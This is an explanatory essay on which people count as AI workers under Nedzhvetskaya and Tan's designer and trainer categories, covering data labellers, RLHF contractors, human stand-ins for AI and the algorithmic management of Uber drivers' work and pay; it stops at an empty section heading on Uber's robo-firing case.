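# Designers and trainers: who counts as an AI worker, and what say it gives them

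## What is an AI worker, and who are the designers and the trainers?

An AI worker is a person whose job involves an artificial intelligence system, though researchers disagree about which jobs qualify. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, limits the term to researchers and engineers in corporate and academic laboratories. Reis excludes people who annotate data, moderate content and maintain platforms, but acknowledges that their labour often goes unseen. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, define the term much more broadly. They include "designers", who design, build or apply AI, and "trainers", who feed data into AI systems, supplement them with human labour or work under the systems' control. Their definition covers both a software engineer at Google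 and a food courier whose deliveries an app assigns.

Who most AI workers are depends on how broadly the term is defined. Engineers and data scientists attract most of the public attention, but they make up only a small fraction of AI's global workforce, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a report on people who do small online tasks for AI companies. The broad definition also suits Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's purpose, which is to explain how people in AI workplaces report harm and why some of them turn to petitions, strikes or lawsuits when managers disagree. An account limited to engineers would leave out, for example, the British Uber drivers who sued in 2020 over what they described as firing by algorithm.

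### How people make and run an AI system

Most current AI systems learn from examples. A program learns to recognise a sofa from pictures that people have labelled, rather than from rules written by a programmer. *Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019), a study of the people behind seemingly automated services, gives the example of the "camelback couch", a sofa with a curved back. A search engine needs at least a few hundred pictures with that label before its software can check whether the shape in a new picture matches them. One of the people who did this labelling, a stay-at-home father whom Gray and Suri call Justin, did not at first know what a camelback couch was and spent "an enormous amount of time" looking up terms. A data labeller is a person who is paid to produce, tag, rate or correct such data.

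Large general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT go through more steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists six. Developers and data workers first collect the data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a usable format. Pre-training then takes weeks or months. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. Post-training refines the model, partly through human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. The report classes post-training as highly labour-intensive, although artificially generated data is starting to reduce the labour. Developers then join the model to other software, such as a chat window or a filter for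 harmful content, and deploy the finished system for its intended use. Afterwards they monitor and update it. These steps often overlap, so labelling and rating can continue long after a product has gone on sale.

Companies also keep people ready to handle cases that their deployed systems cannot. Gray and Suri describe Joan, who works from a house in Houston through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. She judges pictures that social media users have flagged as offensive and that filtering software cannot reliably sort. She earned about $40 for a ten-hour day. More recently, Waymo (2026), which runs a driverless taxi service, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, roughly one for every 43 cars in its fleet. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven American operators of autonomous vehicles, describes such agents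 as giving approvals or clarifications when the software meets a confusing situation on the road. They do not usually steer the cars.

### The definition, clause by clause

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan start with an employment test. A person must be employed by, or have a contract with, an institution that produces or uses AI systems, which may be a company, a university or a non-profit organisation. Freelancers and gig workers, whom platforms pay by the task and usually treat as independent contractors, can pass because the test includes contracts. Staff of organisations that buy their AI from someone else can pass because it includes institutions that use AI. A hobbyist who trains a model at home fails, regardless of skill. The peer-reviewed version, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), keeps the draft's wording.

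The definition applies to more workplaces than the theory that the two authors build on it. Their model of how complaints about harm travel through a workplace covers only those that produce AI systems. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can have AI workers by the employment test, but the model does not describe how the hospital would handle their complaints.

To count as an AI worker, a person must pass the employment test and also be a designer or a trainer. A cook in Google's canteen passes the test but is neither.

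Nedzhvetskaya and Tan define designers as people who "design, construct, or apply" AI technology or the infrastructure around it, and give AI researchers, computer scientists and programmers as examples. Because the definition includes infrastructure, it covers people who never work on a model. In their list of protests, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan class as designers nine Google engineers who refused in 2018 to build a security feature for the company's cloud service because it would have helped Google win military contracts. The word "apply" extends the definition to people who deploy AI systems, even if they had no part in inventing or training them.

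Trainers come in under any one of three clauses:

- The data clause covers workers who feed data into an existing AI technology.
- The human-labour clause covers workers who supplement an AI system that would otherwise fail to perform "intelligently".
- The control clause covers workers whose work an AI system controls.

The word "existing" in the data clause is awkward, because people label a lot of data before the system that will learn from it exists. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan clearly do not mean to exclude those labellers. Elsewhere in the chapter, they credit trainers with coding the benchmark datasets that shape how AI systems handle social concepts, and they expect trainers to re-label data when someone finds a harm. They borrow the phrase "artificial artificial intelligence" workers for people covered by the human-labour clause. Joan fits that description, and Waymo's remote agents also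 fit it as worded.

The control clause takes the word "trainer" furthest from its everyday meaning. Unlike the other two clauses, which cover workers who contribute something to a system, it covers people whose work a system controls, even if they do nothing to improve that system. This practice is usually called algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, monitor, rate or end people's work.

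Ride-hailing drivers count as trainers on two grounds. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list them, along with people who shop for others through an app, among workers who are paid for data they provide to train AI. They also say that AI-powered algorithms control the work of app-based delivery workers, and the same is true of drivers. Either ground is enough, so if a platform stopped using trip records to train its software, its drivers would still be trainers for as long as the software managed them.

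The authors divide AI workers into designers and trainers, but they accept the criticism that trainers' labour matters as much to an algorithm as designers' code. They keep the two names because employers treat the groups differently, and because that treatment affects the grounds on which each group demands a say.

### Consumers, ethicists and managers

Someone who types a query into a search engine also supplies data, and very profitable companies depend on it. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge that consumers create "tremendous value" in this way, but exclude them from the category of AI workers in a footnote. Consumers use the product for their own purposes and get only access to it in return for their behavioural data. Whether someone counts as an AI worker therefore depends on the arrangement under which they supply data, not on how useful the data is.

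Excluding AI ethicists is harder to justify from the definition alone, because many of them pass the employment test and they may have the same technical skills as designers. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan distinguish them from designers because ethicists spend their time studying the harm that systems may do and leave implementation to others. They also argue that ethicists form a community of experts with its own shared experience, because ethicists attend their own conferences, know one another across companies and universities, and work under different institutional pressures. Companies hire ethicists partly for legitimacy, since a firm with ethicists on staff can more easily defend its products.

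In practice, the separation between ethicists and workers is looser. An ethicist inside a company is still an employee who must prove their value to it, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan write that when managers override an ethicist's judgement, the ethicist has to act as a worker. For example, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper that criticised a kind of language model important to the company's search business. Two weeks later, members of her team sent the chief executive a list of demands. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan record this as a collective action, as they do a drivers' strike, and list the participants as ethicists.

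The definition's wording covers managers, who are employees too, but their role in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's model excludes them, because management usually decides what to do about a reported harm. The authors observe that managers seldom need petitions or strikes because they have enough power within the institution to act individually.

### Where the two names come from

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan say they derived the terms "designer" and "trainer" from Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020). *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* divides the development of an AI system into design, training and deployment. Their example is Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union, a rights group, loaded it with arrest photographs and searched them for members of Congress. Of the members it wrongly matched, 40 per cent were people of colour. Amazon replied that the group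 had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a sensitive task.

Dobbe and his co-authors find a contestable decision at each stage of that story. At the design stage, Amazon could have built in limits on how customers might use the service. Training, as they define it, means fitting the model's parameters to data and testing the result. At this stage, Amazon's staff had set the confidence levels with ordinary commercial tasks in mind. At deployment, the decision is what terms users get, including whether they can withdraw from the system or complain about it.

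The workers in this account of training are engineers, not people who label photographs for a fee or drive cars. Under Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's definition, the engineers who fit a model's parameters are designers, and so are the people who run deployment, whom Dobbe and colleagues call "deployment administrators". Nedzhvetskaya and Tan thus turn three stages into two groups of people, and they use "trainer" for workers whom the original paper barely covers. A reader who takes "trainer" to mean "someone who works at the training stage" will therefore misclassify almost everyone. The later version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), supports that reading even less, since it replaces the sequence of stages with a cycle of specification, featurization (settling what the system can represent), optimization and integration.

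### Seven people around one ride-hailing company

Uber is a convenient test of the scheme. The company says it uses machine learning to estimate arrival times and match riders with drivers, and also sells data labelling, including for images and video, to other companies. The table sorts seven people whom a company like Uber employs, contracts or serves.

| Person | Place in the scheme | What decides the case |
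|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Designer | Builds or applies an AI technology |
| Labeller of street images | Trainer | Data clause |
| Checker of failed identity scans | Trainer | Human-labour clause |
| Driver | Trainer | Control clause, and the data clause as well |
| Passenger | Consumer, not an AI worker | Does no work for the company under contract |
| In-house ethicist | AI ethicist | Spends the job studying systems for harm |
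| Manager | Management | Decides how the company responds to a reported harm |

The identity scan connects several of these people. Uber's software regularly asks drivers for a selfie and compares it with the photograph on file. Gray and Suri, drawing on their fieldwork, imagine a driver in Chicago whose account the software suspends because he has shaved off his beard. A woman at her kitchen table in Hyderabad, working through the task platform CrowdFlower, must decide before a timer runs out whether the two pictures show the same man. In 2019 they estimated that such exchanges occurred in about one of every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 times a day. The arrangements may have changed since. Uber told MIT Technology Review for *Uber's Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022) that at least two people review every mismatch, in under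 25 seconds, and Uber's *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025) describes "trained agents" who carry out a multi-step review. The classification is the same whether the checker is a freelancer in Hyderabad or an agent on a payroll, because both meet the employment test.

For the driver, the same scan is an instance of control. When MIT Technology Review surveyed 150 Uber drivers in India, almost half said they had been locked out of their accounts, temporarily or permanently, because of problems with their selfies. The survey was small and relied on self-reports, and Uber replied that it does not deactivate anyone based on facial recognition alone. Even a 48-hour lockout, which one Mumbai driver described, is a decision about whether a person may work. The Microsoft engineer who built the face-matching software is a designer under the verb "construct",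 and the Uber engineer who added it to the app is a designer under the verb "apply".

The data clause fits drivers less neatly than the control clause does. Casilli (2025) argues in *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence* that Uber had for years extracted data from its drivers without paying for it. If he is right, drivers are paid for the ride but provide the data for free, much as passengers do. Unlike passengers, though, drivers are working for money under a contract. In October 2025 Uber began to pay for some data directly. Fortune (2025) reported a pilot in which American drivers who opt in can earn extra between trips by recording speech, uploading documents in various languages and submitting photographs. Drivers who do this work clearly meet the data clause.

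The passenger is an easier case than the one in the paper's footnote. The footnote is about free services, where access is the consumer's only reward, whereas a passenger gives up data and also pays for the ride.

The last two rows of the table depend on what a person mostly does, and a real job can fit more than one row. Uber says it tests its face matching for fairness across skin complexions. Someone whose whole job is to run such tests is an ethicist in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's sense, and an engineer who rewrites the software in response is a designer. A team leader who writes code and rules on complaints about it fits the descriptions of both a designer and a manager, and Nedzhvetskaya and Tan give no rule for choosing between them.

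## Why do data labellers, and people who stand in for AI, count as AI workers?

People who outline pedestrians in street photographs, or decide whether two selfies show the same driver, work on an AI system without writing any of its code. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan count both as trainers. The argument for this is that the system depends on these people's judgements, either because the software learns from them or because a customer receives them in place of the software's own output. The strength of the argument depends on what the work involves, and its importance depends partly on whether AI companies will keep needing that work.

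In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) studied "micro-work", small online tasks that platforms distribute to large numbers of people, and found that it serves three functions. Workers prepare AI by producing and annotating the data it learns from, verify AI by checking and correcting its output, and impersonate AI by doing tasks that a customer may believe software is doing. The "trainer" in the paper's title is only the worker who prepares data, whereas Nedzhvetskaya and Tan use the term for all three kinds of worker and for gig drivers.

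Tubaro and colleagues did their fieldwork in France in 2017 and 2018. They compiled an inventory of platforms from websites, press kits and industry reports, and interviewed three French clients and platform owners. They also paid workers on Foule Factory, a French platform, to fill in a questionnaire, and received 908 complete responses. The paper uses one question from it, which asked people to describe their latest task. The researchers invited 72 respondents to longer interviews, and also spoke to 14 French workers on international platforms and three African workers who did tasks for French clients. They had expected to find only preparation, and added verification and impersonation because of what interviewees told them. This design is good for finding out what kinds of work exist, but it cannot show how common each kind is. The fieldwork also predates ChatGPT by about four years.

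### Preparing AI: from a tag to a model

The French workers recorded themselves reading short sentences aloud, matched photographs of the same product from different online shops, and tagged the places in a CV where the name and address had been. Some drew outlines around the tomatoes in pictures of salads. A teacher doing this task in her spare time understood that it was for a nutrition app, but an unemployed 25-year-old could not see why anyone would need it. Both count as trainers, because Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's definition does not require workers to know what their data is for.

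Other labelling is much grimmer. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller, told the news agency AFP about outlining the wounds of dead people in crime-scene images, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). An AI system needs thousands of such annotated images to learn to write an autopsy report.

Suppose a company wants a model that can tell dogs from other animals. A labeller looks at a picture and tags it "dog". During training, the model gives a probability of, say, 30 per cent that the picture shows a dog. A standard measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeller's tag, here −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce this error, which raises the probability of "dog" for this picture and for pictures like it.

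If the labeller had tagged the same picture "other", the error would have been −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and the adjustment would have lowered the probability of "dog". The program has no information besides the tag about what the picture shows, so a mistaken tag pushes the model in the wrong direction, although many correct tags can outweigh a few mistakes.

As software has come to handle the easy cases, clients have asked people for finer distinctions. Tubaro and colleagues report that a simple category tag cost one or two cents and a box around an object less than ten cents, while an outline accurate to the pixel cost a few dollars. On some platforms, software drew a rough outline for a worker to correct, or labelled pictures when its confidence was high and passed the rest to people.

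### Preparing AI: from a comparison to a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer has no single correct tag, so developers ask people which of several answers is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an earlier relative of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which OpenAI trained its existing model, GPT-3, to imitate. They then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request, and each set gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

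OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. The scores are meaningful only in relation to one another. If A and B are answers to the same request, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller will prefer A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and the probability rises as A's score pulls ahead of B's. To find the scores, the training program minimises −ln P for the answer that the labeller actually preferred, which is the same measure of error as in the dog example. If many people have compared the same two answers, the best-fitting difference between the scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their votes:

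r_A − r_B = ln(votes for A / votes for B)

Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot itself to produce answers with high scores. It subtracted a penalty, scaled by a number called β, when the chatbot moved too far from its earlier behaviour. In the simplest case, only two answers, A and B, are possible, and the chatbot starts by giving each half the time. After training, the odds that it gives A rather than B are e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores.

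One question in the paper is what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. Suppose the direct answer is that the pumpkin explodes, and the hedged answer is that the result depends on too many factors to predict. Ten labellers compare the two, and β is 0.2.

| Labellers who prefer the direct answer | Direct answer's score minus hedged answer's score | How often the trained chatbot gives the direct answer |
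|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | +0.41 | 88% |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 of 10 | −0.41 | 12% |

If two of the ten labellers change their minds, the chatbot goes from usually answering directly to usually hedging. Training can also exaggerate a majority. When the labellers split six to four, the chatbot sides with the six almost nine times in ten. A heavier penalty reduces this effect, and with the penalty weight β at 1, the chatbot would give the direct answer 60 per cent of the time.

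The votes and the value of β are invented, and real training is more complicated. InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 requests together, so a choice about a pumpkin could affect the scores of hedged answers to different questions. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so the "vote" on most pairs of answers was one person's opinion.

The real InstructGPT gave the hedged answer about the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were partly responsible. They had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, so the labellers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to favour them too. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it shows how an instruction to a few dozen people could affect the answers a model gives to all its users.

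The contractors' work had a large effect and took little extra computing. Labellers preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT with human feedback took less than 2 per cent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Some of the labellers who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, so they might have preferred InstructGPT only because it had learned their tastes. However, a separate group who had supplied none of the data preferred it at about the same rate.

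### Whose judgement is it?

A sceptic might reply that the labellers only passed on the researchers' judgement. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They favoured contractors whose choices matched their own, though this was only part of the selection. They told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues accept that they fitted the model to their own preferences as well as the labellers'.

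The instructions still left much to the contractors' judgement. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so in roughly a quarter of cases the label depended on who received the task. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. The tasks were different, but the similar rates suggest that disagreement came more from the difficulty of judging than from carelessness. Following instructions doesn't stop labellers from counting as AI workers, since programmers also work to other people's specifications and are still considered to build software.

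Clients have another kind of control, because they can throw labels away. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 people who commission data work on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many of them screened workers with improvised tests and talked about the people behind the data mainly when the data was bad. Labellers therefore shape a model only through the answers a client keeps. This is a good reason to doubt that labellers have much power over AI systems, but a weaker reason not to count them as AI workers, since the answers that clients keep do go into the model.

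### Verifying what AI produces

Verification happens after a system is in use. J., whom Tubaro and colleagues interviewed, spent six months checking the French version of a large technology company's virtual assistant. She listened to recordings of users, most of them three to 15 seconds long, corrected errors in the software's transcriptions, and tagged noises that might have caused those errors. Engineers could use her corrections to retrain the assistant, so her checking also helped prepare the next version. The company had not told users that someone might be listening. News reports revealing the practice at several companies caused a public outcry in 2019.

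Other people check the text that software extracts from scanned documents. Three African workers told the researchers that they compared this text with images of the documents, filled in gaps and corrected mistakes. Their French clients may have thought the process was automatic, but its accuracy depended on the workers.

Search rating is one of the older forms of this work. A rater sees a request and the results a search engine returned for it, and scores how relevant they are. Google has had its own platform for raters, Raterhub, since 2007, according to Arets in *The myth of automation*, which is based on an interview with Antonio Casilli, a co-author of the French study. Google uses the scores to improve its search algorithms. They help determine what later versions of the software treat as a good result, though a low score does not itself remove a page from anyone's results.

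Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. After the terrorist attacks of 2015 and 2016, a worker whom Tubaro and colleagues call A. spent 30 hours a week for several weeks checking terrorist videos. The researchers discuss this work under the heading of preparation, because people must classify any new kind of material before a filter can learn to recognise it. Moderators also do verification work, as Joan does when she checks flagged pictures on Mechanical Turk. The work can be harmful, and moderators for Meta in several countries have taken legal action over alleged psychological injury.

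However, a moderator counts as a trainer only if their work goes into an AI system or fills a gap in one. Moderators on a large social network with automated filters usually do at least one of these. A moderator who reads complaints on a small forum with no filtering software, and whose decisions aren't used to train AI, does neither. The same test applies to people who transcribe recordings or check invoices.

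### Standing in for AI

Amazon built Mechanical Turk to find duplicate entries in its own catalogue, and later opened it to other companies. It took the name from a chess-playing machine of 1770 that toured the world as a marvel of automation, with a human player hidden inside. Amazon described the service as "artificial artificial intelligence". A programmer sends it a request and receives an answer much as they would with software, but a person supplies the intelligence that the software appears to have.

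Amazon was open about this, but some companies have been less so. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a student who had interned at a French start-up that sold personalised recommendations for luxury travel. The company told customers that an automated system worked out their preferences from social media, but it used no machine learning and sent all of the work to people in Madagascar. This account comes from one disappointed intern, and the researchers do not name the company. The founder of another start-up accused his competitors of the same practice, joking that Madagascar was the leader in French artificial intelligence.

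In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence of AI in only about 60 per cent of them. That would fit the stories of people standing in for AI, but it does not mean that the rest had people secretly doing the work, since a company can sell ordinary software and call it AI. Still, a start-up has a clear financial reason to use people. Machine learning requires expensive hardware, scarce engineers and good data, while a platform can supply workers immediately and cheaply.

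Julie Desk, a French company that sold an email assistant for scheduling meetings, is a better-documented case because the evidence comes from the company itself. For eight months its founders answered every request by hand. They noted which patterns recurred, then wrote software to handle them. Once "Julie" was running, it handled 80 per cent of requests correctly and people corrected the rest. A human operator still approved every reply before it went to a client.

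This product involved all three functions. The founders impersonated an assistant that did not yet exist, their answers helped to prepare the software that replaced them, and the operators then verified its work. Tubaro and colleagues accept that many jobs fall between the three. Google Duplex, a system that phones restaurants to make reservations, also mixes them. In May 2019 people were placing up to a quarter of its calls, partly to train the system.

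The remote agents who help driverless cars belong on the same spectrum. They verify the software's output when they approve a manoeuvre it has proposed, and they supply judgement that passengers might assume the car has when they explain a scene it cannot interpret. Either way, they fill a gap in the system and count as trainers, even if the company doesn't train its software on their answers.

### Are labellers becoming unnecessary?

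Tubaro and colleagues argue that this work is a structural part of the AI industry and will not fade as the technology matures. Companies will keep needing people to prepare data, because they need fresh data whenever they enter a new market or conditions change. A voice assistant for France, for example, has to recognise French accents and the names of French celebrities. Verification is necessary however a system has learned, and people will continue to impersonate AI wherever they can do a task more cheaply. The researchers expect all this to hold as long as AI depends on statistical learning from data and investors keep funding the industry. They add that the work need not remain "micro" or run through platforms.

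Some of their reasoning is now out of date. They thought that learning from unlabelled data was useful mainly for exploratory analysis, and that reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, could work only in specific areas such as games. Language models now get most of their initial training from unlabelled text, and OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to InstructGPT only two years after the paper appeared. The conclusion has held up better, because a chatbot that learns by trial and error needs feedback on whether it has succeeded, and OpenAI's contractors provided this.

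AI can now provide much of this feedback. A developer can have a second model compare two answers under written instructions and use its choices in the same reward formula. The second model can make millions of comparisons without breaks or wages. Models can also write sample questions and answers to train other models, which developers call synthetic data. If these methods worked equally well for everything, laboratories would have little reason to pay people for ratings or examples.

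AI models work best where software can check the result. When a model is learning to program, running its code shows whether it works, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), describes how AI companies pay professionals to write the tests. One of them, a former journalist who goes by the name Katya, took a job through Mercor, a company that recruits people to produce training data. She and several hundred others wrote sample requests, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her whose AI she was training, and the client cancelled the project within days.

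Once Katya has listed what makes a good answer, a model can use her criteria to grade any number of attempts. AI then does the repetitive comparing that InstructGPT's contractors did by hand, while people decide what counts as good. Someone also has to check a sample of the model's grades, because a model that misapplies the criteria will repeat the mistake in many of them.

Laboratories spent heavily on such work in 2026. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays this figure from The Information, an American technology publication. About 91 per cent of the revenue came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be about $400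 million in six months. The work now attracts professionals, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for a civil rights attorney.

Later reports support this. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), announced in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. His claim that more capable models increase the demand for human expertise is also a sales pitch, but his investors have put money behind it. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to sell to Chinese developers.

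Chinese laboratories are buying too, but more carefully. According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), demand has moved from simple tags to complete tasks, simulated environments in which AI can practise, and "verifiers" that check whether it has succeeded. A record of a person doing a whole work task can sell for about 10,000 yuan. Laboratories have started to test whether the data they buy improves their models, and to blacklist suppliers whose data does not. The article also repeats rumours that some suppliers pay experts to put their names to synthetic data, which, if true, would mean that buyers still value human work.

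People may still need to check automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, has such tests. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using it and that a review of 138 of the problems found substantial faults in 59.4 per cent. A model trained with faulty tests could be penalised for correct code or rewarded for bad code. This supports Tubaro and colleagues' claim that verification remains necessary when training methods change, though AI may increasingly help with it.

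Simulated environments may be the bigger threat to labellers. Some researchers expect them to replace human feedback in certain areas, because an AI system that practises in a copy of a company's software can check whether it has completed a task without human feedback. Mercor is preparing for this, and announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI to practise on. People have to build these environments, but many of the builders are software engineers, who would count as designers rather than trainers. Demand for trainers could therefore shrink even if AI companies still needed human work.

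Casilli still held this view in October 2025, when he told AFP that generative AI would need human-verified data for as long as it depended on automated learning. The spending in 2026 supports the narrower claim that laboratories were still paying for human judgement after several years of AI feedback and synthetic data, but it does not show that they always will.

The spending also doesn't show how many people do this work. A laboratory that replaced a thousand labellers, paid a few cents a task, with fifty lawyers could easily spend more. Better AI reduces the human work in each task, but the total also depends on how quickly the number of tasks grows. If driverless cars improve until each one needs remote help half as often, but the fleet doubles, the company needs the same number of agents as before.

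## Why do gig drivers count as AI workers?

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan count gig drivers and couriers as trainers, although most have never labelled a picture or rated a chatbot's answer. There are three possible grounds for this. The first is that software controls their work, which is true of almost every driver, but a driver can be controlled by software without contributing to an AI system. The second is that their trips produce data from which the platform can learn. The third is that some now do paid data tasks between trips, which is clearly a contribution, but few drivers do this work.

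### How software manages a driver

At a traditional taxi firm, a dispatcher decides who gets each job, and a manager deals with pay, complaints and dismissals. Gig platforms leave most of these decisions to software.

When someone orders a meal, dispatch software chooses a courier, suggests a route and sets a delivery time. Meituan and Ele.me, the two largest food delivery platforms in China, call their systems "Super Brain" and "Ark". Ele.me's engineers say that Ark adjusts deliveries for the lunchtime rush, and for whether customers are in high-rises or small neighbourhoods. The companies say that such systems save couriers time by improving routes and distributing orders more efficiently.

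Couriers disagreed, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan recount. They told reporters that the systems left them to find the extra speed themselves, and showed that the apps sent them on dangerous routes, such as the wrong way down a one-way street. China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights group, recorded 45 strikes by food couriers in 2019. Some strikers only wanted higher pay, so the figure doesn't measure opposition to algorithms, but others were protesting against a change in how the platforms' software calculated distance.

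Drivers can usually refuse a job, but they may not know how refusing will affect the work they are offered later. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with 15 British Uber drivers, some of whom suspected that the software offered less work to people who turned jobs down. One driver described rejecting two jobs, hearing nothing and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The researchers later found that drivers whose hourly pay had held up tended to accept slightly more jobs. This doesn't establish that Uber penalises refusals, but a driver who believes it does has a reason to accept bad jobs.

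Uber also uses software to set drivers' pay. It used to calculate British fares from the distance and duration of the trip and take a fixed share, first 20 per cent and later 25. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to the whole country. The software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, taking into account the location, the time, the probability that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

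Binns and colleagues measured the effects with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps drivers use their legal right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The researchers combined the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, and compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after.

| Measure | Before | After |
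|---|---|---|
| Average pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation but don't subtract fuel, insurance or repairs. The two rows differ so much because Uber doesn't pay drivers for the time they spend waiting for a job. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole two-year period, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

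Uber has said that its average share is stable, and the researchers agree that the mean stayed at 25 per cent. Uber could still gain, because it took a larger share of expensive trips. For example, if one passenger pays £10 and another pays £40, Uber keeps £12.50 at a flat 25 per cent. If it instead takes 10 per cent of the lower fare and 40 per cent of the higher one, its average share is still 25 per cent, but it keeps £17. The study found that the higher the fare, the larger Uber's share and the less the driver earned per minute.

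Drivers also complained that they could no longer predict what a trip would pay. The researchers tested this by training models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay for the next year's trips. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips from 2023, which means its squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average.

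The researchers conclude that drivers with years of experience may no longer know what to expect, but their results are mixed. A model trained on trips from 2017 predicted 2023 pay fairly well, scoring 0.79. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 when predicting 2024 pay, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

The study's drivers also volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for them, so they may not represent Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. The researchers could not separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as the number of drivers competing for work. However, the study's records come from Uber's own systems, which makes them better evidence about pay than drivers' recollections. Riders in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also complain of unpredictable pay, according to a Human Rights Watch report of May 2026 summarised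 in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *HRW report finds exploitative working conditions for gig workers*.

The platform monitors drivers while they work. Uber's files record when each driver was waiting, travelling to a passenger or on a trip, and include profiles and scores. Customers' ratings feed the algorithms that assign work and set pay, according to *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025), which draws on earlier research. The paper also reports that African-American workers receive lower ratings. A customer's prejudice can therefore reduce a driver's income without anyone at the platform deciding that it should.

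The last step is deactivation, when the platform closes a driver's account. This can happen after a failed identity check or when software finds a pattern resembling fraud.

It seems reasonable to say that software controls gig drivers' work. Once drivers log in, it determines which jobs they are offered and at what price, and it may also help determine whether they can log in the next day. Platforms can reply that drivers, unlike ordinary employees, choose their own hours and may log off whenever they like. That freedom is real, but it only covers whether to work.

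A harder question is whether the software is AI. Uber's old fare formula was simple arithmetic, so drivers at that time could meet the control clause only because of other software, such as the system that matched them with passengers. The case for counting drivers is stronger under dynamic pricing, but Uber has not published enough about the method to settle it.

### The Uber "robo-firing" case

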